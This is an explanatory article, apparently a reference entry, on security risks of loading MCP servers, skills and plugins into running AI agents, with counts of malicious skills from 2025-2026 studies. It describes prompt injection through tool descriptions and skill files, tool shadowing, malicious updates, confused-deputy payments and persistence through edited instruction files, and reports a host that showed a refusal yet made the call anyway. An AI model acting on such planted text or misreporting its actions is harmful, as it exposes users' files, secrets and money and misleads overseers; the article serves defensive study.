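# Loading outside code into running AI agents: security and reliability risks

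## What does it mean to load outside code into a running agent?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called the host, that lets it act. By itself, the model only produces text. The host reads that text, carries out the actions named in it, such as searching files or sending a message, and puts the results into the model's next input. An action that the model can call by name is a tool. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are hosts for programming work.

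Dynamic loading is the general term for connecting new or changed code to an agent that is already deployed or running. Developers once fixed an agent's tools when they built it, but now an agent often gains tools after deployment, from people its developers never dealt with. For example, a user may install a package from a public catalogue, a company may rewrite the service behind a tool the agent already has, or another agent may share a procedure it has written. Browser extensions and phone apps are added in much the same way, but a person decides when to open an app, whereas an agent's model usually picks the tool and writes its input.

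### The parts of a tool

A tool has two parts, a descriptor and a handler. The descriptor is the part the model sees: a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. The handler is the code that runs when the model calls the tool, and the model normally doesn't see it. Binding means connecting the tool's name to the handler that will run.

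Hosts commonly find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), governance of the standard has since passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

### One call, step by step

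Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy some meeting notes, and the host has a connection to an MCP server with a small text cleaner. In the current version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange begins with a request from the host, `tools/list`. The server replies with its descriptors. The text cleaner's might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "clean_text",
  "description": "Remove double spaces and blank lines from a passage",
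  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "text": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["text"]
  }
}
```

The host copies the descriptor into the model's input, next to the user's request. The model then produces a call, which consists of the name `clean_text` and one argument, the untidy notes. None of the tool's code has run yet. The host asks the user for permission if its settings require that, finds the server that provides `clean_text`, and sends it a `tools/call` request with the same name and argument. The server's handler, perhaps five lines of code that collapse repeated spaces, runs and returns the tidy text. The host adds this text to the model's input, and the model continues. If the handler rejects the argument, it returns an error message by the same path. The host should pass that on too, since the model can often retry with a corrected call.

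Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that a tool call identifies neither the descriptor the model read nor the handler that will run. The host chooses the handler afterwards, by selecting the program, its configuration and, for a large service, which of several running copies will take the request. In the meantime, a user may spend minutes deciding whether to give permission, the connection may drop, or the operator may release a new version. The model cannot check that the code that runs is the code whose description it read.

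A tool's description is only its author's account of the tool. Servers can attach further notes about how a tool behaves, but the Model Context Protocol requires a host to treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can both offer a tool named `search`, so the host needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix.

### Changes during a session

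An MCP server's list of tools can change while the agent is working. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, part of the documentation for the protocol's official Python toolkit, includes an example. A note-keeping server starts with one tool for editing notes and another named `enable_search`. When the model calls `enable_search`, the server adds a third tool, `search`, and sends a notification that its list has changed. A host that receives the notification requests the list again, and the model can then search the notes without a restart.

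Since July 2026, a host gets these notifications only if it has opted in, according to that version's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers must now also include with each tool list a suggested time for which the host may reuse its stored copy, which is five minutes in the specification's sample reply. A notification sent while a host is disconnected is lost. Hosts also respond differently to the notifications they receive. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, made the code editor Zed reload its tools automatically; users previously had to restart the server. Users of Cursor, another editor, complained in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that it did not reload its tools when notified.

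These mechanisms only cover the list. If an operator rewrites the text cleaner's handler but not its descriptor, the list stays the same, so the server has no change to report in a notification, and a host that requests the list again gets the same result.

### The routes by which code arrives

MCP servers are one of several ways to load outside code into a running agent. The ways differ in where the code runs, who can change it, and how soon a change reaches the agent.

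| Route | Where the code runs | Who can change it | Can a change take effect during a session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function imported into the host | Inside the host's own process | Anyone who can write to the host's extension folder, sometimes the agent itself | Yes, after a reload command |
| Local MCP server | A separate process on the user's machine | The publisher, through a new release; anyone who can edit the installed files | New tools, yes, if the host acts on the notification; rewritten code, usually after the server restarts |
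| Remote MCP server | The operator's machines | The operator | Yes, at any time, with no action by the user |
| Skill with scripts | Wherever the host runs commands | The author, through an update; anyone who can edit the folder | Yes, for a script that changes before the agent runs it |
| Plugin with automatic commands | Usually the user's machine | The developer and anyone who controls the release process | Yes, after a reload command |
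| Code from another agent | Wherever the receiving host runs its other tools and skills | Any person or agent who can write to the shared library | Yes, if the agent fetches from the library as it works |

Outside code is closest to the agent when it runs inside the host's own process. A Claude Code plugin can contain JavaScript functions that the host calls directly, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* calls such a plugin a "mod". Letta Code, another coding agent, also has mods, and Letta intends agents to write them. The agent saves a file to a folder and tells the user to type `/reload`, which makes the new function live. A function running inside the host's process shares memory with the host, with no operating-system boundary between them.

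The software company Red Hat distinguishes local from remote MCP servers by whose machine they run on. Both kinds use the same protocol, and the descriptor alone does not show which kind is behind it. A local server's code stays the same until somebody updates it, and the user can prevent unexpected changes by pinning the tool to one exact version. With a remote server, the user has no local code to pin. The operator can replace the handler between two calls or, as Kim and Kang demonstrated, after the model forms a call but before it runs.

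A skill is a folder with written instructions for the agent, often with scripts it may run. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. A skill for PDF files might instruct the agent to run a bundled script that extracts the text. That script can download and run more code, so a user who reads the whole folder may still not see all the code that will run. Where the code runs depends on the host. Li and colleagues found that the same skill runs in a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what code can reach) on Anthropic's developer interface, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. However, Claude Code now offers isolation modes too.

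Plugins are installable packages that can combine skills, MCP servers and hooks. A hook is a command that the host runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before each tool call, without the model deciding to run it. Anthropic's security guidance plugin, a harmless example, makes Claude review its own code changes for common vulnerabilities, and the user doesn't have to invoke anything after installing it. Claude Code loads plugins when it starts or when the user types `/reload-plugins`. Red Hat (2026) advises maintainers that anyone who installs a plugin trusts the developer's whole release pipeline, meaning the accounts, repositories and build systems that turn source code into a download. A break-in at any point in that pipeline endangers every machine that installs or updates the plugin.

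Software agents passed procedures to one another before language models existed. Today's agents keep libraries of skills, which they extend and revise from experience. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers, most of them on such libraries and 103 of them from 2026. One system in the survey, SkillClaw, develops shared skills from the interactions of many users, so an agent may load code that a model wrote while solving another user's problem. According to *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), a revised skill can enter later runs without explicit human review.

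### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is the access code has merely because of where it runs. On an ordinary computer, the operating system gives permissions to user accounts, so a program the user starts can open the user's files and pass that access to any program it launches. When a host launches a local MCP server, or runs a plugin's hook or a skill's script, the new process inherits the user's access unless someone has restricted it. Anthropic's introduction to Claude Code plugins states that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you."

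The text cleaner needs only one string of text, with no files, passwords or network connection. When it runs as a local server, it can usually reach all of these anyway, including the user's documents and saved login keys. The input schema restricts what the model can send to the handler, but not what the handler does afterwards. If the tool ran as a remote server, it would have no access to the user's disk, but it would still receive whatever text the model sends it. This is one reason the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts show users the arguments before a call goes out.

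ChatGPT Plugins, an early extension system for language models that OpenAI introduced in 2023, kept all third-party code on the provider's servers. Each plugin could perform only the operations in a formal list, and OpenAI reviewed plugins before publication. Li and colleagues rate the system safer than both MCP and skills on every security property they compared. Few developers or users adopted it, partly because writing the list required programming skill and partly because the list could not express a procedure with many steps. OpenAI shut it down in April 2024. Skills removed both obstacles but dropped the review and the binding list of operations. A skill also gets all its authority at admission, when somebody first checks, approves and enables it, and that approval covers every later use.

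### Why people want it

Much of the appeal of a common protocol is that it requires fewer integrations. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of linking ten AI applications to a hundred tools, which could once take a thousand separate integrations. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations, and nobody has to rebuild an application when a new tool appears. The operator of a remote server can also fix a bug for every user at once, but the same control lets the operator change the handler without telling anyone.

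Late loading also saves space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at a time. Every descriptor uses some of that space. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, too many extensions can fill the window or add noise that makes the model less effective. Claude Code therefore starts a session with only the names of MCP tools and short descriptions of skills, and fetches a tool's full schema when the model needs it. The Cursor thread describes servers that also save space, adding a user's personal tools only after login, or tools for a particular programming framework only after detecting a project that uses it. Both designs need a host that accepts new tools mid-session.

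### The size of the ecosystem

In July 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits, which programmers use to build servers and hosts. By mid-November the Python and TypeScript kits alone had reached about 656 million downloads in 30 days, according to package registry data in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. These numbers are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. They are better evidence of growth. Monthly downloads of the TypeScript kit rose more than eightfold between November 2025 and October 2026.

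The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue, listed 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026. About 60 percent of them had first appeared since the beginning of September. Other directories are smaller, and Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* puts two of them at over 21,000 and over 23,000 servers. All these counts exclude servers that companies run only for themselves. Li and colleagues report that community marketplaces for skills hold hundreds of thousands of packages, in a format that several dozen agent products now accept.

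The registry also keeps a separate entry for every version of a server. On the same day in November it held 257,748 entries, or about four per server.

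## What can loaded code do once it is inside?

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by when the harmful content arrives and how it acts. It can arrive at admission, when the user first approves the tool, or in a later update. It can act directly, through the code in the handler, or indirectly, through text that steers the model into doing something the user did not ask for. The text cleaner described above can illustrate all four combinations.

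| When the harm arrives | How it acts | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At admission | Directly, in the handler | The first release cleans text and also sends the user's login keys to a stranger | A reviewer who reads the code before installing it; later, someone who monitors the program's file access and network traffic |
| At admission | Through instructions to the model | The description asks the model to add a private file to the text it sends for cleaning | Anyone who reads the full description; the model, which may refuse; a user who checks the arguments of each call |
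| In a later update | Directly, in the handler | The first release is honest; the second has the same description and output but also places orders in the user's name | Someone who compares the new code with the old (with a remote server, only the operator can); the service that receives the orders |
| In a later update | Through instructions to the model | The first release is honest; a later one adds to its description a request to call another tool | A host that compares the new description with the approved one; the model; a user who sees the extra call |

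The model cannot detect harmful code in a handler, because that code never enters its input. Kan and colleagues built an updated text cleaner with such a handler. When the user asked for a cleaned document, the model made one call and received the complete cleaned text. During that call, the handler also created an order at a test service the researchers ran. The agent's own record contained one ordinary call. The order appeared only in the service's records and in an alert from a program monitoring the handler. A permission prompt would not have helped, because users can approve a call without checking the code behind it.

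Harmful instructions are usually easier to find than harmful code, because the model has to be able to read them. But Pillar Security, a security company, showed in 2025 that invisible characters can hide instructions from a person reviewing a coding assistant's project files. Harmful instructions are also less reliable than code, because the model may ignore them. In the update experiment by Kan and colleagues, they succeeded much less often than code in the handler.

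### Using inherited access

Loaded code often starts with all the access of the user who installed it, so it rarely has to break into anything. In December 2025, the security research team Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill they presented as a GIF converter. Li and colleagues report that the skill's script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a ransomware program that encrypts the user's files, and returned harmless-looking output to the agent. The model received that output but never the script's source code, so it could not flag the attack.

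Li and colleagues use such cases to define a "consent gap". Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* the smaller set that a skill declares. A user who installs the skill means to approve *D*, but installation grants *A*, so the skill can also use the undeclared actions in all later sessions. Declaring fewer actions shrinks *D* but does not change *A*. A GIF converter therefore gets the same access as a system administration tool, unless the host restricts them.

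### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone misleads into using its access for them. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

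*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a version with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finances, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The second agent calls a payment tool with a valid password, and the payment goes through. The bank can confirm who made the request, but cannot know that a stranger's email caused it. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agent received the misleading request as ordinary text among other text, and the model might act on it in one run but not in another.

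In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can mislead real agents in the way this thought experiment describes. They searched the source code of 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 routes by which text from a skill might reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or changing a file. They then generated plausible skills containing unique marker strings and had the agents use them. They counted a route as a flaw only if the marker appeared in the operation's arguments and the harmful effect occurred, such as a change to a test file.

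All 11 agents had at least one flaw, for a total of 104. Of these, 49 let a skill's author choose a command for the agent to run, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, 5 sent network requests to an address the author chose, and 1 ran injected code. OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's machine, had the most flaws, with 24. In one run, the user only asked OpenClaw to use a skill and follow its instructions. OpenClaw took a value from the skill's file and ran it as a command, using access it already had.

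Much of the problem lies in how hosts present skills to the model. When Wang and colleagues moved the skills' text into a user's message, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. In the rest, the models took different routes or filled in different arguments rather than openly refusing. OpenClaw's standing instructions tell the model to read a matching skill and follow it, which gives text written by a stranger the authority of official guidance.

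These runs used permissive settings, with no person approving each step. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the flaws, have approval rules that users can configure. Under the strictest settings that still allowed unattended runs, 31 of the 89 flaws remained exploitable, either because the host never checked the operation against the rules or because the rules didn't cover it. Every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the counts could be lower with a model that follows such instructions less often.

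Wang and colleagues also ran 633 published skills, and 743 of the 2,963 runs, or 25 percent, used one of the vulnerable routes. Using a route is not a sign of malice, because ordinary skills also need to run commands and write files. A host that closed these routes would break many harmless skills. But small edits to skills that used the routes were enough to produce 15 complete attacks, including some that stole passwords.

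### Taking another tool's name, or changing its use

A host that connects to several servers merges their tools into one list. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two problems that can follow. In a name collision, equally trusted servers offer tools with the same name, and the host cannot tell which tool a call refers to. In shadowing, a less trusted server offers a tool with the same name as a more trusted server's tool, such as `delete_file`, and the host may send the less trusted server a call meant for the trusted one. Checking each server separately would miss both problems, because the conflict exists only in the merged list.

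In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) checked four hosts for such conflicts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. Cursor confused tools that shared a name. It prefixed each tool in the list with its server's name but ignored the prefix when it made the call, so it always ran whichever tool came first, even when the model had correctly chosen the other.

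A tool can also change how the model uses a different tool, even if it is never called, because the model reads all the descriptions before it chooses. Li and Gao wrote a tool for adding numbers and stated in its description that emails should go to a different address. When the user then asked the agent to send an email, the model often replaced the recipient, and the legitimate email tool sent the message to the wrong person. The attack worked in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with most of the models they tried. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Only Cline showed the full arguments by default, so users of the other hosts would have seen little more than a message that the email had been sent.

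Li and Gao ran each test five times, with models in common use in 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their results show that these attacks were possible then, but do not give a success rate for today's hosts and models. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists more ways to attract calls, such as tool names with look-alike letters from other alphabets and descriptions full of common search terms, but does not measure how well they work. The use of descriptions has some experimental support, since Li and colleagues cite work in which the model reliably chose tools whose descriptions had been optimised for it.

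### Acting without a call

Some loaded code runs before the model does anything. Red Hat warns that a compromised plugin hook could read cloud passwords or install more software at the start of every session, without the user noticing. In February 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed that settings in a project folder could make Claude Code run commands at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

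Harmful instructions in a skill's description can influence the model even if the user's task never needs the skill, because hosts load the descriptions of all installed skills at start-up. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer who studies a skill's long main text but skims its short description has neglected the more consequential part.

A plugin that isn't malicious can open the same route to outsiders. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Red Hat reports that the company Pluto Security tested Hookify with five sets of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary project conventions, and that Claude Opus 4.6 leaked passwords or other secrets from the user's machine every time. The attacker only needed to place a file in a folder that the user would open. Anthropic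 closed the report, saying that Hookify worked as designed and that a user who marks a folder as trusted also trusts the instructions inside it.

### What remains after removal

Uninstalling a skill does not undo what it has already done. Many agents read standing instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session. A skill that can write to the disk can add a line to these files, and the agent cannot tell that line from one the user wrote. The line influences later sessions even if the user has deleted the skill or never activates it again. Changes to the host's settings can also persist. The security company Snyk therefore advises users to inspect these files after they install a skill from an untrusted source.

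Copies of the skill itself may also survive. Zenity Labs, another security research group, reported a campaign of malicious skills in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing, and on the machines of people who had already installed them. The skill format has no way to recall these copies.

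Li and Gao found a less harmful trace in all four of their hosts. After they removed a server, models could still find its tools in the conversation history, and the hosts tried to call them. These calls failed because the server was gone, but a failed call could lead the model to pick an unsuitable tool instead.

### Trust that passes down a chain

Red Hat describes trust in plugins as transitive, meaning it passes from each part to whatever that part uses. A skill may invoke a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the installation, not to the individual steps.

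A plugin's scripts commonly depend on packages from public registries outside the plugin, and a script that does not name an exact version may get whichever version is newest when it runs. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack in which a script is harmless when a reviewer reads it, but an attacker later publishes a malicious version of a package it uses, and the next run downloads that version automatically. Aikido Security, another security company, found skills that told agents to run packages that did not exist because a language model had invented their names. Attackers later registered those names.

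An agent can also receive new instructions after it loads a skill. Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, with 6.7 million installations in total, refer the agent to an outside source of instructions, which the source's owner could change at any time. The researchers also built such a skill and made it harmful by changing only the web page it pointed to.

Under Kan and colleagues' classification, these cases belong with later updates because the harm occurs after admission. But the tool the user installed has not changed, so comparing its old and new files would show no difference.

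### When the host itself has flaws

Most checks on a tool depend on the host to carry them out. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of one host, OpenClaw, for flaws in this layer. They expect similar agents to have the same kinds of flaw, but did not examine those agents.

They began with 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between late January and mid-May 2026. An advisory is a public notice about a flaw, usually with a fix. They kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable code that their tools could scan. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The flaws lay in how the host builds the model's input, runs tools and skills, isolates them, communicates over networks, and checks who may do what. The advisories covered 84 technical classes, of which these were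 the most common:

| Class of flaw | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | Someone gets around a check on what they may do |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file path leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Outside input becomes part of a command |
| Improper access control | 21 | The host restricts access wrongly or not at all |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | An attacker chooses an address that the host then contacts |
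| Missing authorization | 18 | The host skips a check it should make |

These numbers illustrate the many ways a host can fail to enforce its own rules. Every part of the host runs with the user's full access, so nothing inside it keeps a mistake in one part from affecting the others. The numbers are not evidence that OpenClaw is less safe than other hosts, since a project that looks harder for flaws will publish more of them.

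Zhang and colleagues explain how this can defeat protections that work correctly on their own. A sandbox does not help if the host looks for a tool's files outside it, nor does a permission check if the host runs a skill's setup command first. Other hosts have had similar real flaws. Claude Code ran commands before asking about trust, and Cursor called a different tool from the one the model had chosen. The approval rules that Wang and colleagues tested failed partly because some operations never reached them.

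Finding such flaws automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried two established code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 advisories set aside for testing. Semgrep caught 22 percent and CodeQL caught 14 percent. With additional rules written for agents, they caught 67 and 75 percent. These rates may be too high, because a warning counted as a catch if it fell anywhere in a file that the fix had changed. On the current version of OpenClaw, each scanner with the new rules produced about 3,500 warnings. A reviewer checked 50 of them and judged 6 to be correct, so a maintainer would have to check about eight warnings to find each useful one.

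### Demonstrated and inferred threats

Li and colleagues sort the threats to skills into 19 scenarios and rate the public evidence for each. The scenarios fall into seven categories: supply chain compromise, abuse of consent, prompt injection (text that misleads the model), code execution, data theft, persistence, and spread between agents. Seven documented incidents cover 11 of the scenarios.

Real attackers carried out only two of these incidents, the July 2026 campaign and an earlier one called ClawHavoc, which researchers disclosed that February. Both campaigns used skills with names similar to those of popular skills, inflated their download counts, and stole passwords and keys. The other five were demonstrations or vulnerability reports by security researchers, which show that an attack works but not that criminals use it.

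Evidence from outside the seven incidents supports five more scenarios, such as planting instructions in an agent's memory files. The remaining three are inferences from how skills work. One concerns an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies the list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it, so a user could rely on a limit that does not exist. Li and colleagues cite no attack that exploits this difference.

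Another inferred threat is a script that collects environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start, which often include passwords for several services. Something similar happened in the Hookify tests, but the model itself leaked the data, without a malicious script. The last inferred threat is a harmful skill whose instructions spread to agents that never installed it. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed in 2024 that instructions can copy themselves between connected agents, but Li and colleagues found no documented case that began with a skill.

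## How much of the code on offer is harmful?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are harmful range from about 1 in 600 to nearly half, mostly because they count different things. The low estimates cover skills confirmed to be malicious, meaning that the author built them to do harm. The high ones cover every skill that a scanner flagged, including skills whose authors meant no harm but wrote careless code or gave them more access than they need. Nearly all the large counts concern skills, although researchers have also surveyed MCP servers.

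### The main counts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the first large count in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced skills, they collected 42,447 of them from two community marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After they removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, 31,132 remained. They searched the scripts for risky patterns and used a language model to classify the instructions, but did not run the skills. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of the skills and a high-severity pattern, such as disguised code, in 5.2 percent. They considered these high-severity patterns a strong sign of malicious intent.

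*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of the 98,380 skills listed on the same two marketplaces in January 2026 were malicious. The team, which included some members of the first, used a pattern search to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. The team ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords, and recorded the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. Two researchers then examined the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. This is a minimum, because each run was limited to 60 seconds and the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

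In early February, the security vendor Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills: everything ever hosted on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, and the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh. It found a critical problem in 534 skills and some security flaw in 1,467. Its staff manually confirmed that 76 were malicious. But the title of Snyk's post includes the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads", which overstates the number of confirmed cases by a factor of about 19.

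Snyk's researchers also wrote a technical report on the same February scan, released as a preprint in May, so it is not a second count. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, explain that they did not have time to review every flagged skill, which makes 76 a minimum too. The share of ClawHub skills containing passwords or keys is 10.9 percent in the post but 0.7 percent in the report.

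Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 unique skills from three marketplaces and GitHub in March. They suspected that scanners raise false alarms by examining each skill apart from the software project it belongs to. For example, a skill that reads a database password looks alarming unless it is seen as part of a project for managing databases. The researchers took a random sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with their projects' documentation and code. Only 15, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious.

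That percentage is a share of the skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The sample also contained no skills from ClawHub, because they have no GitHub project to compare them with. As a check, two people reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless, but with so few projects, the result is statistically compatible with up to about 15 percent being malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also place a harmful skill in a convincing project.

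*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, published the marketplace's own verdicts on the 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. A language model gave nearly all the verdicts, based on results from security scanners and other information about each skill. It rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

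The largest count comes from the security vendor ESET. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious.

The latest count comes from *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It covers 35,878 skills that people and organisations had submitted to VirusTotal, which classed 6,637 of them as malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62 percent contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. Snyk, by contrast, reported malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed cases. The two vendors probably define malicious code differently, since Snyk's scanner also counts harmful commands in a skill's written instructions.

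| Source | Skills examined | Flagged as risky | Judged malicious | Basis for the malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 (December 2025) | 26.1% | No verdict | None |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 (January 2026) | 4.4% | 0.16% | Test runs, then two reviewers |
| Snyk | 3,984 (February 2026) | 36.8% | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 on Skills.sh (March 2026) | 19.3% | No verdict | None |
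| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 (May 2026) | 37.8% | 0.3% | Automated verdict by the marketplace |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 (first half of 2026) | 2.8% | 0.3% | The vendor's classification |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submissions (October 2026) | Not given | 18.5% | The vendor's automated analysis |

### Vulnerable and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit. For example, a text cleaner that downloads a package without naming an exact version is open to the package attack described earlier. A malicious skill is designed to do harm, such as sending the user's login keys to a stranger.

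Both text cleaners would count towards the 26.1 percent. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malice, negligence, and patterns that could enable harm even if the author made no mistake, because their method cannot reliably tell the three apart. In a smaller sample sorted by purpose, they flagged 67.4 percent of the security-testing skills. These skills are meant to probe systems for weaknesses, so their normal work resembles an attack.

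The marketplace's "suspicious" label is just as broad. Koc and colleagues mention a skill for controlling a Roku television device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which they regard as a genuine tool. It received the label because it could also accept commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. Even a skill labelled "malicious" may not attack the person who installs it. One of the 206 skills with that verdict automates a web browser and openly advertises ways around websites' defences against bots.

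Vulnerable skills still need attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7 percent of ClawHub skills fetch content from outside sources, where an attacker could leave instructions for the agent. An honest author can repair such a skill or warn its users, but a marketplace has to remove a malicious one. Readers can't tell from a percentage that combines the two kinds how many skills need a repair or warning and how many need to be removed.

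### How false alarms inflate a rate

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner can flag far more harmless skills than malicious ones. Suppose a marketplace lists 100,000 skills, of which 200 (0.2 percent) are malicious. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 4 percent of the harmless ones would flag 180 malicious skills and 3,992 harmless ones. Counting all 4,172 flagged skills as malicious would give a rate of 4.2 percent, about 21 times the true rate.

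Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that are correct. Here, 180 of 4,172 flags are correct, so precision is about 4 percent. If the scanner wrongly flagged only one harmless skill in a thousand, it would flag about 280 skills in total. Its precision would rise to 64 percent, and the announced rate would fall to 0.28 percent, close to the true rate.

Real scanners cover this whole range. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the pattern search flagged 4,287 skills and the later steps confirmed 157, a precision of at least 3.7 percent. The more selective detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces. Two of the paper's authors checked them all and confirmed 400, or 65 percent. The detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reached 83 percent precision on the cases its reviewers could decide, or 89 percent if security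 testing tools count as malicious.

The 26.1 percent figure is high because the definition of a vulnerability is broad, not because of false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their method on 200 hand-labelled skills. Its precision was 86.7 percent, and it found 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the full collection, the corrected share is 26.1 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27 percent. This is slightly higher than the reported figure because the method misses more vulnerable skills than it wrongly flags.

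Scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub and found that 82 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. The results differ partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal's antivirus engines mainly recognise known malware in bundled files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks the instructions for signs of excessive access.

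The choice of scanner can change how safe a marketplace appears. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged between 16.7 and 41.9 percent of ClawHub's skills, with VirusTotal flagging 36.2 percent. By the end of May, VirusTotal flagged only 7.7 percent. ClawHub had about four times as many skills by then, and vendors revise their scanners, so the drop does not show that ClawHub had become five times safer.

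### What gets into the count

VirusTotal's 18.5 percent figure describes only the skills that people have submitted to it. The submitter may be a worried user or a researcher gathering malware, so submissions can contain a much larger share of malicious skills than a marketplace does.

Removals, by contrast, lower marketplace counts of harmful skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, or 17 percent of those they first collected, because the source had disappeared. They warn that malicious skills are probably more common among these, since platforms and users remove such skills after discovering them. Snyk avoided this problem by using a historical copy of ClawHub, but its rate is therefore higher than the rate among skills users could still install.

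One publisher can also account for much of the malicious code found. Liu, Chen and colleagues attributed about 85 of the 157 skills they confirmed as malicious (54.1 percent) to a single actor, who produced them from templates and impersonated well-known brands. Without those skills, the malicious share of the two marketplaces would fall from 0.16 to 0.07 percent. If the same actor had uploaded a thousand more copies, the share would have risen to over 1 percent, even though the number of attackers had not changed.

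Counting by project instead of by skill can raise the rate further, because a project with many skills has more chances to be flagged. On Skills.sh, scanners flagged 19.3 percent of skills, but 45.9 percent of projects contained at least one flagged skill.

These rates don't measure the chance that a particular user has installed something harmful. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13 percent chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random. In Snyk's own scan, none of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh had a critical problem. But popularity doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because attackers can inflate download counts. The rates also reflect only what skills contained on the day of the scan, so they miss skills that become harmful after installation.

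### The ClawHub campaign

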